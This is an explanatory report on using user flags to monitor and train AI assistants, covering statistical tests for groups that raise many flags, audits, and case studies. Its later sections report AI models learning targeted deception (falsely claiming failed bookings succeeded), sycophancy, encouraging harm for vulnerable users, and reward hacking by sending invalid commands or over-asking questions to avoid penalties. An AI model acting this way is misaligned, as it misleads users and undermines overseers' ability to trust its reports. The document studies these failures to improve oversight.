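- *Evaluation-conditional action*: certain results lead the administrator to act, for example by withdrawing a new version.

VAERS is one of their main models. Patients, health workers and manufacturers report to it, and an unusual number of reports about one side effect leads to further research and, if necessary, a public warning.

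Existing ways of collecting AI failures usually lack at least one of the components. Public incident databases mostly gather news stories about many systems, so they contain little information about how any one system behaves. Bug bounties, which pay people to find flaws, focus on fixing each flaw separately. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no mainstream public system for AI that meets their definition.

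Their definition of the people affected can include non-users, such as a chatbot user's family or patients whose doctor uses an AI scribe. If one of them filed a report, the operator would have to work out which conversation it concerned.

### Testing whether a group supplies too many flags

A fault that affects everyone shows up in the overall flag rate, but one that affects only a small group may not. Dai, Gradu and colleagues designed a test for faults concentrated in one group. It divides each group's share of flags by its share of users and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen threshold, β. If β is 1.5, a group that makes up 20% of users triggers the alarm when it submits more than 30% of flags.

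Groups can overlap, and they needn't be demographic. The researchers suggest testing for a faulty batch of medicine by grouping patients by the batch they received. An assistant's operator could group answers by language, topic, app version or customer. When some people use the assistant much more than others, a group's share of answers is a better basis for comparison than its share of users.

Flags arrive one at a time, and an operator wants to know about a problem as soon as possible. But repeating an ordinary statistical test every day makes a false alarm more likely. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks, so the operator can run it after every flag.

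One of the versions that Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried works like a series of bets. The software starts with an imaginary stake of 1 for each group and bets that the next flag will come from that group. With p as the group's share of users and λ (lambda) as the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, the stake changes as follows:

flag from the group: stake × (1 + λ(1 − βp))

flag from anyone else: stake × (1 − λβp)

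For a group with 20% of users, a β of 1.5 and a λ of 1, a flag from the group multiplies the stake by 1.7 and any other flag multiplies it by 0.7. If the group supplies exactly 30% of flags, the average multiplier is 1 (0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1), so the stake grows on average only if the group supplies more than 30%. The software adjusts λ based on earlier flags.

If the group isn't over-represented by a factor of β, the chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator that tests 20 groups at once has 20 chances of a false alarm, so each stake has to reach 400 instead. This Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. It delays real alarms only a little because a winning stake grows exponentially. If half of all flags came from the group in the example, its stake would typically reach 400 after about 70 flags.

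The mathematics assumes that flags are independent, but one person who flags 50 answers in an afternoon, or an online campaign that gets hundreds of people to flag answers, can be enough to set off the alarm. Counting each user once per problem helps with repeat flagging, and reading the flags helps with campaigns.

### From too many flags to too many failures

Supplying too many flags doesn't prove that a group gets worse answers, because its members may just complain more readily. To deal with this, Dai, Gradu and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which applied to an assistant is:

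report-to-incidence ratio = P(flag) ÷ P(failure)

In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, 100 failures and 30 flags, the ratio is 0.30. This is higher than the flag sensitivity of 0.20 because it also includes the 10 flags on good answers.

Relative risk is the group's failure rate divided by the failure rate for all users:

relative risk = P(failure | group) ÷ P(failure)

Rearranging the definition of the ratio gives P(failure) = P(flag) ÷ ratio, both for the group and for everyone. Substituting this into the relative risk gives:

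relative risk = [P(flag | group) ÷ P(flag)] × [overall ratio ÷ group's ratio]

By Bayes' rule, the first bracket equals the group's share of flags divided by its share of users, which is the quantity the test examines. If the test raises an alarm, that bracket is at least β. If the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the overall one, the second bracket is at least 1/b. Therefore:

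relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

In the researchers' example, no group's ratio is more than 25% above the average, so b is 1.25. If a group supplies at least 1.75 times its share of reports, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, which means its members experience harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

The conclusion depends on b, which the operator can't learn from flags alone, and 1.25 may be optimistic. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* states that the drug-safety centre in the Spanish region of Valencia had received reports of only 27.54% of the Guillain–Barré cases that health records showed after COVID-19 vaccination. It also cites an earlier study in which the percentage reported ranged from 12% to 64% depending on the vaccine. If users reported 30% of harms on average and one group reported 64%, that group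 could supply twice its share of reports without suffering any more harm than average. An alarm is therefore a good reason to audit a group's answers, but the operator shouldn't announce a disparity on that basis alone.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues applied the test to VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and estimated each group's share of vaccinations from national figures. The next table shows how many reports each version of the test needed to raise an alarm with β set to 2, and the date in 2021 when it would have done so. The two counting versions raise an alarm when a group's number of reports exceeds the expected number by a safety margin. The approximate one uses a smaller margin, and its guarantee against false alarms holds only for large numbers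 of reports.

| Version of the test | Men aged 18 to 29 | Boys aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate counting | 34 reports (February 22) | 256 reports (May 10) |
| Strict counting | 69 reports (March 28) | 530 reports (May 30) |
| Betting | 61 reports (March 23) | 241 reports (May 8) |

All three identified groups that researchers later confirmed were at higher risk. The alarm for boys came later partly because regulators didn't authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. But the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for. In early 2021, somebody would first have had to notice the doctors' case reports. An operator testing every type of complaint in every group would also need a stricter correction for multiple tests.

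The mortgage test was harder. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a mortgage despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting among refused applicants. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings for the betting version.

| Who was most likely to report | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of first group found | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of first group found |
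|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with weak finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In each case, the test found the groups with a genuinely higher risk, even when most reports came from people whose refusal might have been justified. A high β made the test very slow, and in one of the 100 orderings for the first row it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which is mathematically valid.

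The approximate counting version did worse under the least favourable pattern. With β set to 1.6, it raised an alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it identified had an average relative risk of 1.05. Under that pattern, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so by the formula an alarm at 1.6 guarantees a relative risk of only 1.6 ÷ 2.7, or about 0.6. The betting version did well in the same conditions partly because of the pattern of harm in these data, and it might do worse on another system.

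### A group that fails more and flags less

The test protects against groups that complain too much but can't detect groups that complain too little, which probably include users with low literacy.

A hypothetical assistant gives 10,000 answers. One group makes up 20% of users and gets 20% of the answers. The assistant fails in 10% of its answers to the group and 5% of its answers to everyone else. Members of the group flag 5% of the failures they receive, other users flag 20%, and nobody flags a good answer.

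| | Group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Flags | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flags | 11% | 89% | 100% |

The group's relative risk is 10% ÷ 6%, or 1.67, well above the 1.4 in the researchers' example. But the group supplies only 11% of flags, about half its share of users, so the test doesn't detect the higher risk. Ten times as much data wouldn't help, because the group's share of flags would stay about the same. To supply 20% of flags, in line with its share of users, the group would have to flag 10% of its failures, twice its current rate.

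The full formula is still correct. With a report-to-incidence ratio of 0.05 for the group and 0.15 overall, it gives (0.111 ÷ 0.2) × (0.15 ÷ 0.05) = 1.67. It would be a mistake to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the group gets equally good answers. A dashboard of flag rates would be even more misleading, because it would show 0.5% for the group and 1% for everyone else. A manager might then spend the repair budget on everyone else.

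A stratified audit, which oversamples the group's answers, will fix this, but more flags from the same people won't. With 400 random answers from the group and 400 from everyone else, reviewers would expect to find about 40 failures in the first set and 20 in the second. The margin of error for this 5-percentage-point difference in failure rates is about 3.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewing all 800 answers takes 80 hours at six minutes each. The operator has to choose the groups in advance, and an audit stratified by language will miss a problem that affects only people using a screen reader.

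The operator can also use the audit to estimate how readily each group reports failures, by dividing its confirmed flags by its estimated failures. If one group received 20,000 of a month's 100,000 answers and the audit put its failure rate at 10%, it would have had about 2,000 failures. With 100 confirmed flags, its flag sensitivity would be 5%. If everyone else's sensitivity was 20%, the operator could divide the group's confirmed flags by 0.05 and everyone else's by 0.20 in later months, which would show the disparity in failures without a new audit. These corrections are rough, because with 40 failures in a sample of 400, the group's flag sensitivity could be anywhere from about 4% to 7%. They also go out of date when the button, the users or the assistant changes.

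Public-health officials sometimes treat a low number of reports as a warning that the reporting system may not be working. *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region* used countries' reporting rates to check whether their safety surveillance was working. Reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome after the AstraZeneca vaccine ranged from 0.93 to 11.59 per million doses among countries that reported any cases, and eight countries reported none. Chance may explain part of that range, especially in small countries. Even so, an operator that gets no flags from one region should first check that people there can see the flag button.

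### What a falling flag rate can mean

A fall in flags may not mean that the assistant has improved, though managers will be tempted to present it that way. The table shows four ways an assistant's flag rate could drop from 3% to 2%. It starts from the earlier example, in which the assistant failed on 10% of questions and users flagged 20% of failures and about 1% of good answers.

| Cause | What changed | What the operator would find |
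|---|---|---|
| A better model | The failure rate fell from 10% to 4.7% | A random audit turns up about half as many failures |
| Discouraged users | Users flag 10% of failures instead of 20% | A random audit turns up as many failures as before |
| Different users | Newcomers, who flag 1% of answers, grew from a third of usage to two-thirds, while regulars still flag 4% | The flag rate within each group is unchanged |
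| A hidden button | Half of all usage moved to a new app with the button inside a menu, where people flag 1% | The rate fell only in the new app, starting on the day of its release |

The operator can check the last two causes using only its logs, so it should compare the flag rate within each group of users and each version of the app before paying for an audit. If the rate has fallen everywhere, a random audit of 1,000 answers can distinguish between the first two causes. Reviewers can expect to find about 47 failures if the model has improved and about 100 if users have become discouraged. They must apply the same standard as in the previous audit, and the operator should check this by mixing some old answers in with the new ones.

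Several causes can operate at once. New users may ask easier questions and also complain less, so the failure rate could fall even if the model is no better. Running a fixed set of old questions through both versions of the model shows whether the model itself has improved, since users don't affect that test.

When an audit points to discouraged users, the operator needs to know whether they have stopped noticing failures or stopped reporting them. People who still notice failures but no longer flag them will often correct the assistant in the chat, ask the same question again or phone the helpline. If these reactions hold steady while flags fall, the problem is probably the button or the response to flags. People whose last flag never got a reply, for example, may have stopped sending them. If the reactions also fall and the audit still finds as many failures, the answers may have become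 more convincing without becoming more accurate.

The operator can separate these causes much more easily by changing the model and the button in different weeks. Releasing each change to a random half of users is better still, because the other half shows what would have happened without it. After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

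A rise in flags is just as ambiguous. Reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome after vaccination increased sharply around the world from 2010, and *Global burden of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome over 170 countries* attributes this to greater awareness and more effort to report. In October 2026, the US health department announced a plan that includes payments to doctors who report suspected vaccine side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). If the payments work, reports will rise even if the vaccines cause no more harm than before. An operator that starts rewarding users for flags should therefore start a new series of figures instead of comparing them with the old ones.

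### Who should hold the reports

The operator is the obvious choice to run the audit, since the button is in its product. It knows when it changed the model, has the usage figures, and can withdraw a bad version within hours. But it can also define the problem narrowly, ignore the results, or keep them to itself. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic had the reports and the power to act, yet it took more than a month to reverse the first change. Fortune (2026) wrote that the slow response was testing developers' loyalty. A customer without access to the reports would have had trouble showing that the problem was more than bad luck.

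An organisation that buys an assistant, such as a hospital with an AI scribe, can hold its own staff's reports. It can change its rules on when to use the product and press the supplier for a fix, and it has less reason than the supplier to downplay a problem. Its main weakness is that it has only its own users' flags. A fault that affects one appointment in 10,000 may produce one report at each of 30 hospitals, so that none of them sees a pattern.

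Outside bodies can combine reports from many organisations and apply public or legal pressure. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, collected data from volunteers about YouTube's recommendations. It found that the recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result. Dai, Raji and colleagues warn that many such projects depend on grants and disappear when the money runs out.

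An outside body also receives a smaller and more selective set of cases. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and the database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is more likely to be included than less visible harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in another country. Outside databases therefore also undercount harm to groups that report little, and they usually lack the usage figures needed to correct for this.

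*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. This separates the people who collect reports from those who can punish. A similar arrangement could help employees who use an assistant at work and don't want their manager to read their complaints. Of the 12 AI reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only three allowed anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Their own form lets a person send one report to several developers and databases at once, though they designed it mainly for researchers and security specialists.

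For most assistants, the operator should probably collect the flags, and somebody else should receive enough data to check its conclusions. Customers should get copies of their own users' flags, with the model version attached. An independent body should get regular counts of answers, flags and confirmed failures for each version and each main group of users. Those counts would be enough to run the sequential test without exposing anyone's conversations. They would miss failures in a group that rarely flags, so the independent body also needs the right to audit a random sample of answers, either by reading them with users' permission or by sending its own reviewers to work inside the operator's systems.

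## What happened when models were trained on user reactions

An operator can also use flags to train the assistant. The best-documented attempts to train on user reactions used thumbs ratings, heart emoji and behaviour such as whether someone kept chatting, rather than escalations. None of the accounts describes reviewers checking whether each reaction was deserved.

A model trained on flags can also raise its score without giving better answers. It may pick up different habits from a model trained on hearts, because people press a flag button for different reasons than they give hearts.

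### A test on simulated users

In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to please users played by another language model rather than real people. This small Meta model already had safety training. The simulated users scored each answer from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to give more answers like the thumbs-up ones and fewer like the thumbs-down ones.

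The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the risks |
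| Political questions | Agreement | Agree, even with extreme views |

The booking setting comes closest to flag suppression. The booking software always returned an error that users couldn't see. When the assistant admitted the error, users tended to rate it badly. After training, it often said the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if there had been no error, or suggested the user reconsider the trip because of the weather. Its ratings improved, even though no tickets had been booked.

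The model had behaved well in nearly all of these situations before training, and the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users in a therapy-style chat who rewarded encouragement to gamble, since it's unrealistic to assume that everyone would. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to encourage those users to gamble and gave everyone else sensible advice. It could identify the 2% because their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

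Another version used a less obvious clue. Half of the users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the only difference in their notes was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to give harmful answers based on the colour. When the opening messages were identical, it could only use how the conversation developed, and it made more mistakes. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

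An operator would have trouble noticing such a narrow problem. A random audit of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with the vulnerable 2%, and those users would have no complaints. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting persisted even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The model scored better on the standard tests, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away.

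Second, they had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. The four versions of this filter they tried often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but it steered users away from booking instead. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors.

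Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the set-up is artificial. Real booking systems don't fail every time, and people who take up smoking on a chatbot's advice don't reliably return to thank it. The same behaviour appeared in three other models, but these were also small, the largest having 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted deception, but not how often it would in practice.

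All of these simulated users reacted sincerely, but a coordinated group that submits false feedback can also corrupt a model trained on it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For the GPT-4o update that users ridiculed in April 2025, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model handled memory and more recent data, among other things.

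Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It doesn't blame user feedback alone, and it hasn't published an experiment measuring how much that feedback contributed.

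Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of New York Times reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone called the new version, known internally as "HH", too sycophantic. HH had won the A/B tests because people returned to it more often. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Either way, the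 company gave user metrics more weight than its testers' doubts.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from usage data, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28, and finished about 24 hours later.

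Ratings had thus favoured the behaviour that users' open complaints later helped expose. The raters and the complainers may have been different people, but the same person could do both, because a rating covers only one answer, and a slightly flattering answer can easily seem the nicer of two. The problem becomes obvious only when someone notices that the assistant praises everything, or sees someone else's screenshot of it praising a terrible idea.

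Even earlier, some written messages had shown signs of trouble, though they weren't complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March 2025 the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. These users were delighted and would probably have given a thumbs-up. Someone reading the emails could see that something odd was happening, which a count of thumbs-down ratings would not have shown.

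### Hearts on Meta AI

Meta has published much more detail about how it trained on reactions. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They raised the share of hearted messages in the million training examples to 10% so that the reward model had enough to learn from. Every message without a heart counted as a negative example, so a good answer that nobody reacted to was treated the same as a bad one.

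The reward model was very good at its narrow task of predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained on hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change each version had made in how often real users gave hearts.

The researchers then trained three versions of a larger model with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight for hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

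| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% range from under 1% to about 19%.

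The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. A model can make any message look like the end of a chat more easily than it can make the chat more satisfying. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

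Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version. But the version with a weight of 0.1 said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. This could affect flags too, because users have less opportunity to say that an answer didn't help after the assistant has said goodbye.

The paper's introduction says that hearts rose while helpfulness and safety held steady, but its figures show that helpfulness and safety both got somewhat worse. The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are informative. On the usual interpretation of such scores, a drop of 0.25 means Meta's annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56% of the time.

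Hearts also did little to reward accuracy. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals low scores because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering such cases out of its training data helped only marginally, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score instead. Optimising for hearts mostly made the assistant more cheerful, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

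The reward model predicted hearts almost perfectly across past versions, but hearts were a poor guide to whether an answer was right, so a better reward model would not have solved this.

### Thumbs data in CharacterFlywheel

A second Meta project ended up using reactions more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, measured as breadth (how regularly people chat) and depth (how much they chat when they do).

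The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team used reward models to predict those choices and to check each new version. A version's win rate is how often a reward model scores its replies higher than those of the previous version. The team calculated separate win rates for conversations with the public and for conversations with in-house testers and contractors.

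| Version | Win rate, public | Win rate, in-house | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12, from November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on public conversations but was also the clearest failure with real users. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into the kinds of replies where the reward model's scores were unreliable. Those scores came from models of annotators' preferences, not from thumbs data, so the same kind of failure can happen when trained people supply the judgements.

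After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%. The paper says that later versions stayed within this limit, but version 14 scored 68.1% on public conversations and did very well. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 percentage points, compared with 3 for version 11 and 11 for version 14. One failure is too little evidence for a firm rule about either measure.

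The team also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up ratings and whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The paper describes four biases in this data:

- *Delayed feedback.* Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model of thumbs-up ratings therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
- *Endings.* Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
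- *Uneven ratios.* The balance of positive and negative ratings varies by activity, for example between romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can score well by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- *Earlier turns.* The reward model gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed and too little to the latest reply.

Flags could easily have the same biases. A user might put up with three poor answers and flag the fourth, and a reward model trained on those flags could learn to recognise annoyed users instead of bad answers.

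Because of these biases and the failure of version 12, Nie and colleagues decided to use models of user reactions only to help rank candidate replies, not directly in reinforcement learning. The software generates several replies to the same message, scores them, and adds the best one to the training data if its score is high enough. This limits how much a flawed score can change the model, because the software can only choose among replies that existing models already produce.

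Ranking isn't complete protection, however. Han and colleagues also had their software pick the best of four candidates, and their model still said goodbye too often. They repeated the process for around 10,000 steps, with the updated model supplying new candidates, and a weak preference for "bye" can grow considerably over that many rounds. Ranking is safer mainly when the reaction score is one of several and the process doesn't repeat too many times.

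Nie and colleagues also tried to predict thumbs-down ratings and written feedback, the signals most like a flag. They used only the models for thumbs-up ratings and continued conversation, which had performed more consistently. The paper doesn't give results for the negative signals, so it's unclear whether they were too rare, too noisy or unhelpful for some other reason.

### When bad reactions lower the score

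Two other companies have described training in which signs of dissatisfaction counted against the model. One is Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) predicted 39 user behaviours, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or returning the next day. They then tested ways of combining these predictions into a score, mostly on simulated users who continued 1,500 real conversations.

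When the mental health software chose whichever reply was most likely to win agreement, signs of distress in the simulated users' messages fell by 2.9 percentage points, and the messages became 2.4 words shorter. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the users were disclosing less, not feeling better. A drop in flags would likewise be flag suppression if users were reporting fewer of their problems rather than having fewer.

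The researchers got better results from a score that combined 26 predictions, with complaints and disagreement counting against a reply. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight replies reduced complaints slightly, by 0.16 percentage points. But training a model on the same score with reinforcement learning raised complaints by 0.84 points and lengthened its replies from 116 to 253 words without adding much substance. A score that is safe for choosing among replies can still cause problems when a model is trained on it.

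The company then trained a model on pairs of better and worse replies and tested it for three weeks on real users, with about 6,700 in each group. The share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points. Users also more often agreed, showed appreciation and gained insights, but complaints did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

The other company makes the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding assistant, Composer, on real users' reactions as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and 2.28% more of the assistant's edits stayed in the code. The second figure makes the first more convincing, because people who had just stopped complaining would presumably still have deleted bad code.

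Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved the commands it sends to read files and run programs. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer began sending invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Those failures didn't count against it until the engineers started treating invalid commands as bad examples.

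Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise because it looked polite, and asking is often right when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged Composer from asking too much, and the share of replies with edits fell. The engineers noticed the decline and changed the reward. Thumbs-up ratings at Meta had the opposite effect and undervalued clarifying questions, so a detail of the scoring can determine whether an assistant asks too many questions or too few.

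Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes cheating easier to catch, because people with work to do notice when the assistant isn't helping. That is plausible for code, where a programmer can see that the assistant hasn't made an edit, but less so for questions about benefits or medicines, where users miss many wrong answers.

### What carries over to reviewed flags

In each case, developers found the problem by looking at something other than the score they were trying to raise. OpenAI looked at complaints, Meta at a count of goodbyes and a second win rate, Slingshot AI at the length of users' messages, and Cursor at how often its assistant edited code. Reactions may still help with training. Composer's edits lasted longer, and OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

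None of the cases shows what would happen if a model were trained on escalations that people had reviewed. Users give hearts for warmth, often at the end of a chat, but they escalate to get a better answer. Escalations should therefore be less biased towards cheerfulness than hearts are, although nobody has tested this.

Flags are also much scarcer. Meta trained its reward model on about 100,000 messages with hearts. An assistant that receives 1,200 flags a month would need about seven years to collect as many. A smaller set might be enough, particularly if reviewers also write corrected answers, but the published results don't show how small it could be.

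The most important difference is the review itself. The next table gives invented figures for two situations, each with 100 cases. In the first, a booking has failed and the assistant can either admit it or claim success. In the second, the assistant gives a wrong answer in either a plain or a very confident tone. The figures for wrong answers come from the earlier example of an assistant that learned to sound more confident.

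| What the assistant does | Flags | Flags that reviewers confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the booking failed | 30 | 0 |
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 5 | 5 |
| Gives a wrong answer in a plain tone | 20 | 20 |
| Gives the same wrong answer confidently | 10 | 10 |

If training penalises every flag, lying about the booking is the better strategy, as it was for the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Honesty becomes the better strategy if training penalises only confirmed flags, reviewers accept an honest error message as a good answer, and some users come back to complain when they find they have no ticket.

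Reviewing flags doesn't help with wrong answers, because reviewers can reject a mistaken flag but can't catch a wrong answer that nobody flagged. A confident tone therefore still halves the penalty for wrong answers.

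## Training on flags without rewarding silence

The simplest way to train on flags is to reward the assistant for drawing fewer of them. In the running example, 2% of answers are failures that users flag. The table shows three ways training could halve that figure.

| What the assistant learns | Answers that fail | Failures users notice | Noticed failures they report | Flagged failures, as a share of all answers |
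|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| To get more answers right | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1% |
| To sound surer and leave out caveats | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| To flatter users, promise to do better or talk them out of complaining | 10% | 40% | 25% | 1% |

Only the assistant that gets more answers right has improved. In the last two rows, failures stay at 10% while flag sensitivity falls from 20% to 10%, which is flag suppression. A reward based on the number of flags is the same for all three assistants.

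Because the three rates multiply, cutting any one of them by a given percentage cuts flagged failures by the same percentage. Training therefore tends to change whichever rate is easiest to move. To fail less often, a model has to get facts right across thousands of subjects, but sounding more confident reduces flags on all of them at once. Training can produce this confident tone without the model intending to deceive anyone.

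### Six uses of a flag

Developers can still use flags to improve an assistant without creating this incentive. The table below lists six uses, starting with the one that puts the least pressure on the model to avoid flags.

| Use of the flag | What the operator gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the knowledge base | Later users get the right information | A mistaken correction reaches everyone |
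| Add a test case | New versions have to handle the same question | Developers tune the assistant to the known questions |
| Choose which answers experts label | Experts find failures much faster than by reading at random | Failures that users miss never reach the experts |
| Train on the expert's corrected answer | The model sees what a good answer looks like | The model copies the expert's style but not the substance |
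| Train a reward model on expert verdicts | Software can score millions of answers | The model exploits the reward model's mistakes |
| Reward the absence of flags | The operator needs no experts | The model suppresses flags |

Using flags to correct documents and add tests doesn't change the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so the model has no score to raise. An operator should exhaust these uses before training on flags.

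### Repairs that leave the model alone

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs of this kind for an assistant that helps people use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. The cases came from the assistant's logs rather than user flags, but flagged answers could go through the same process.

Diagnostic software first assigns each bad answer a cause: missing documentation, a failed search, poor instructions, a model error or a broken tool. Experts labelled the causes of 150 answers and explained their reasoning, although about two-thirds of the answers got only one expert's label. Staff used the explanations to revise the software's rules and prompts. The software then agreed with the experts on 123 of the 150 answers, up from 108. Among the 52 answers that the team had kept out of the design work, it agreed on 40, up from 35.

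The team tried twelve changes and kept three, which together produced 15 extra agreements. One change added nine and the other two added three each. The smaller gains are less certain because even a meaningless edit to a prompt altered the assigned cause for 9 of 171 answers in one run and 11 in another.

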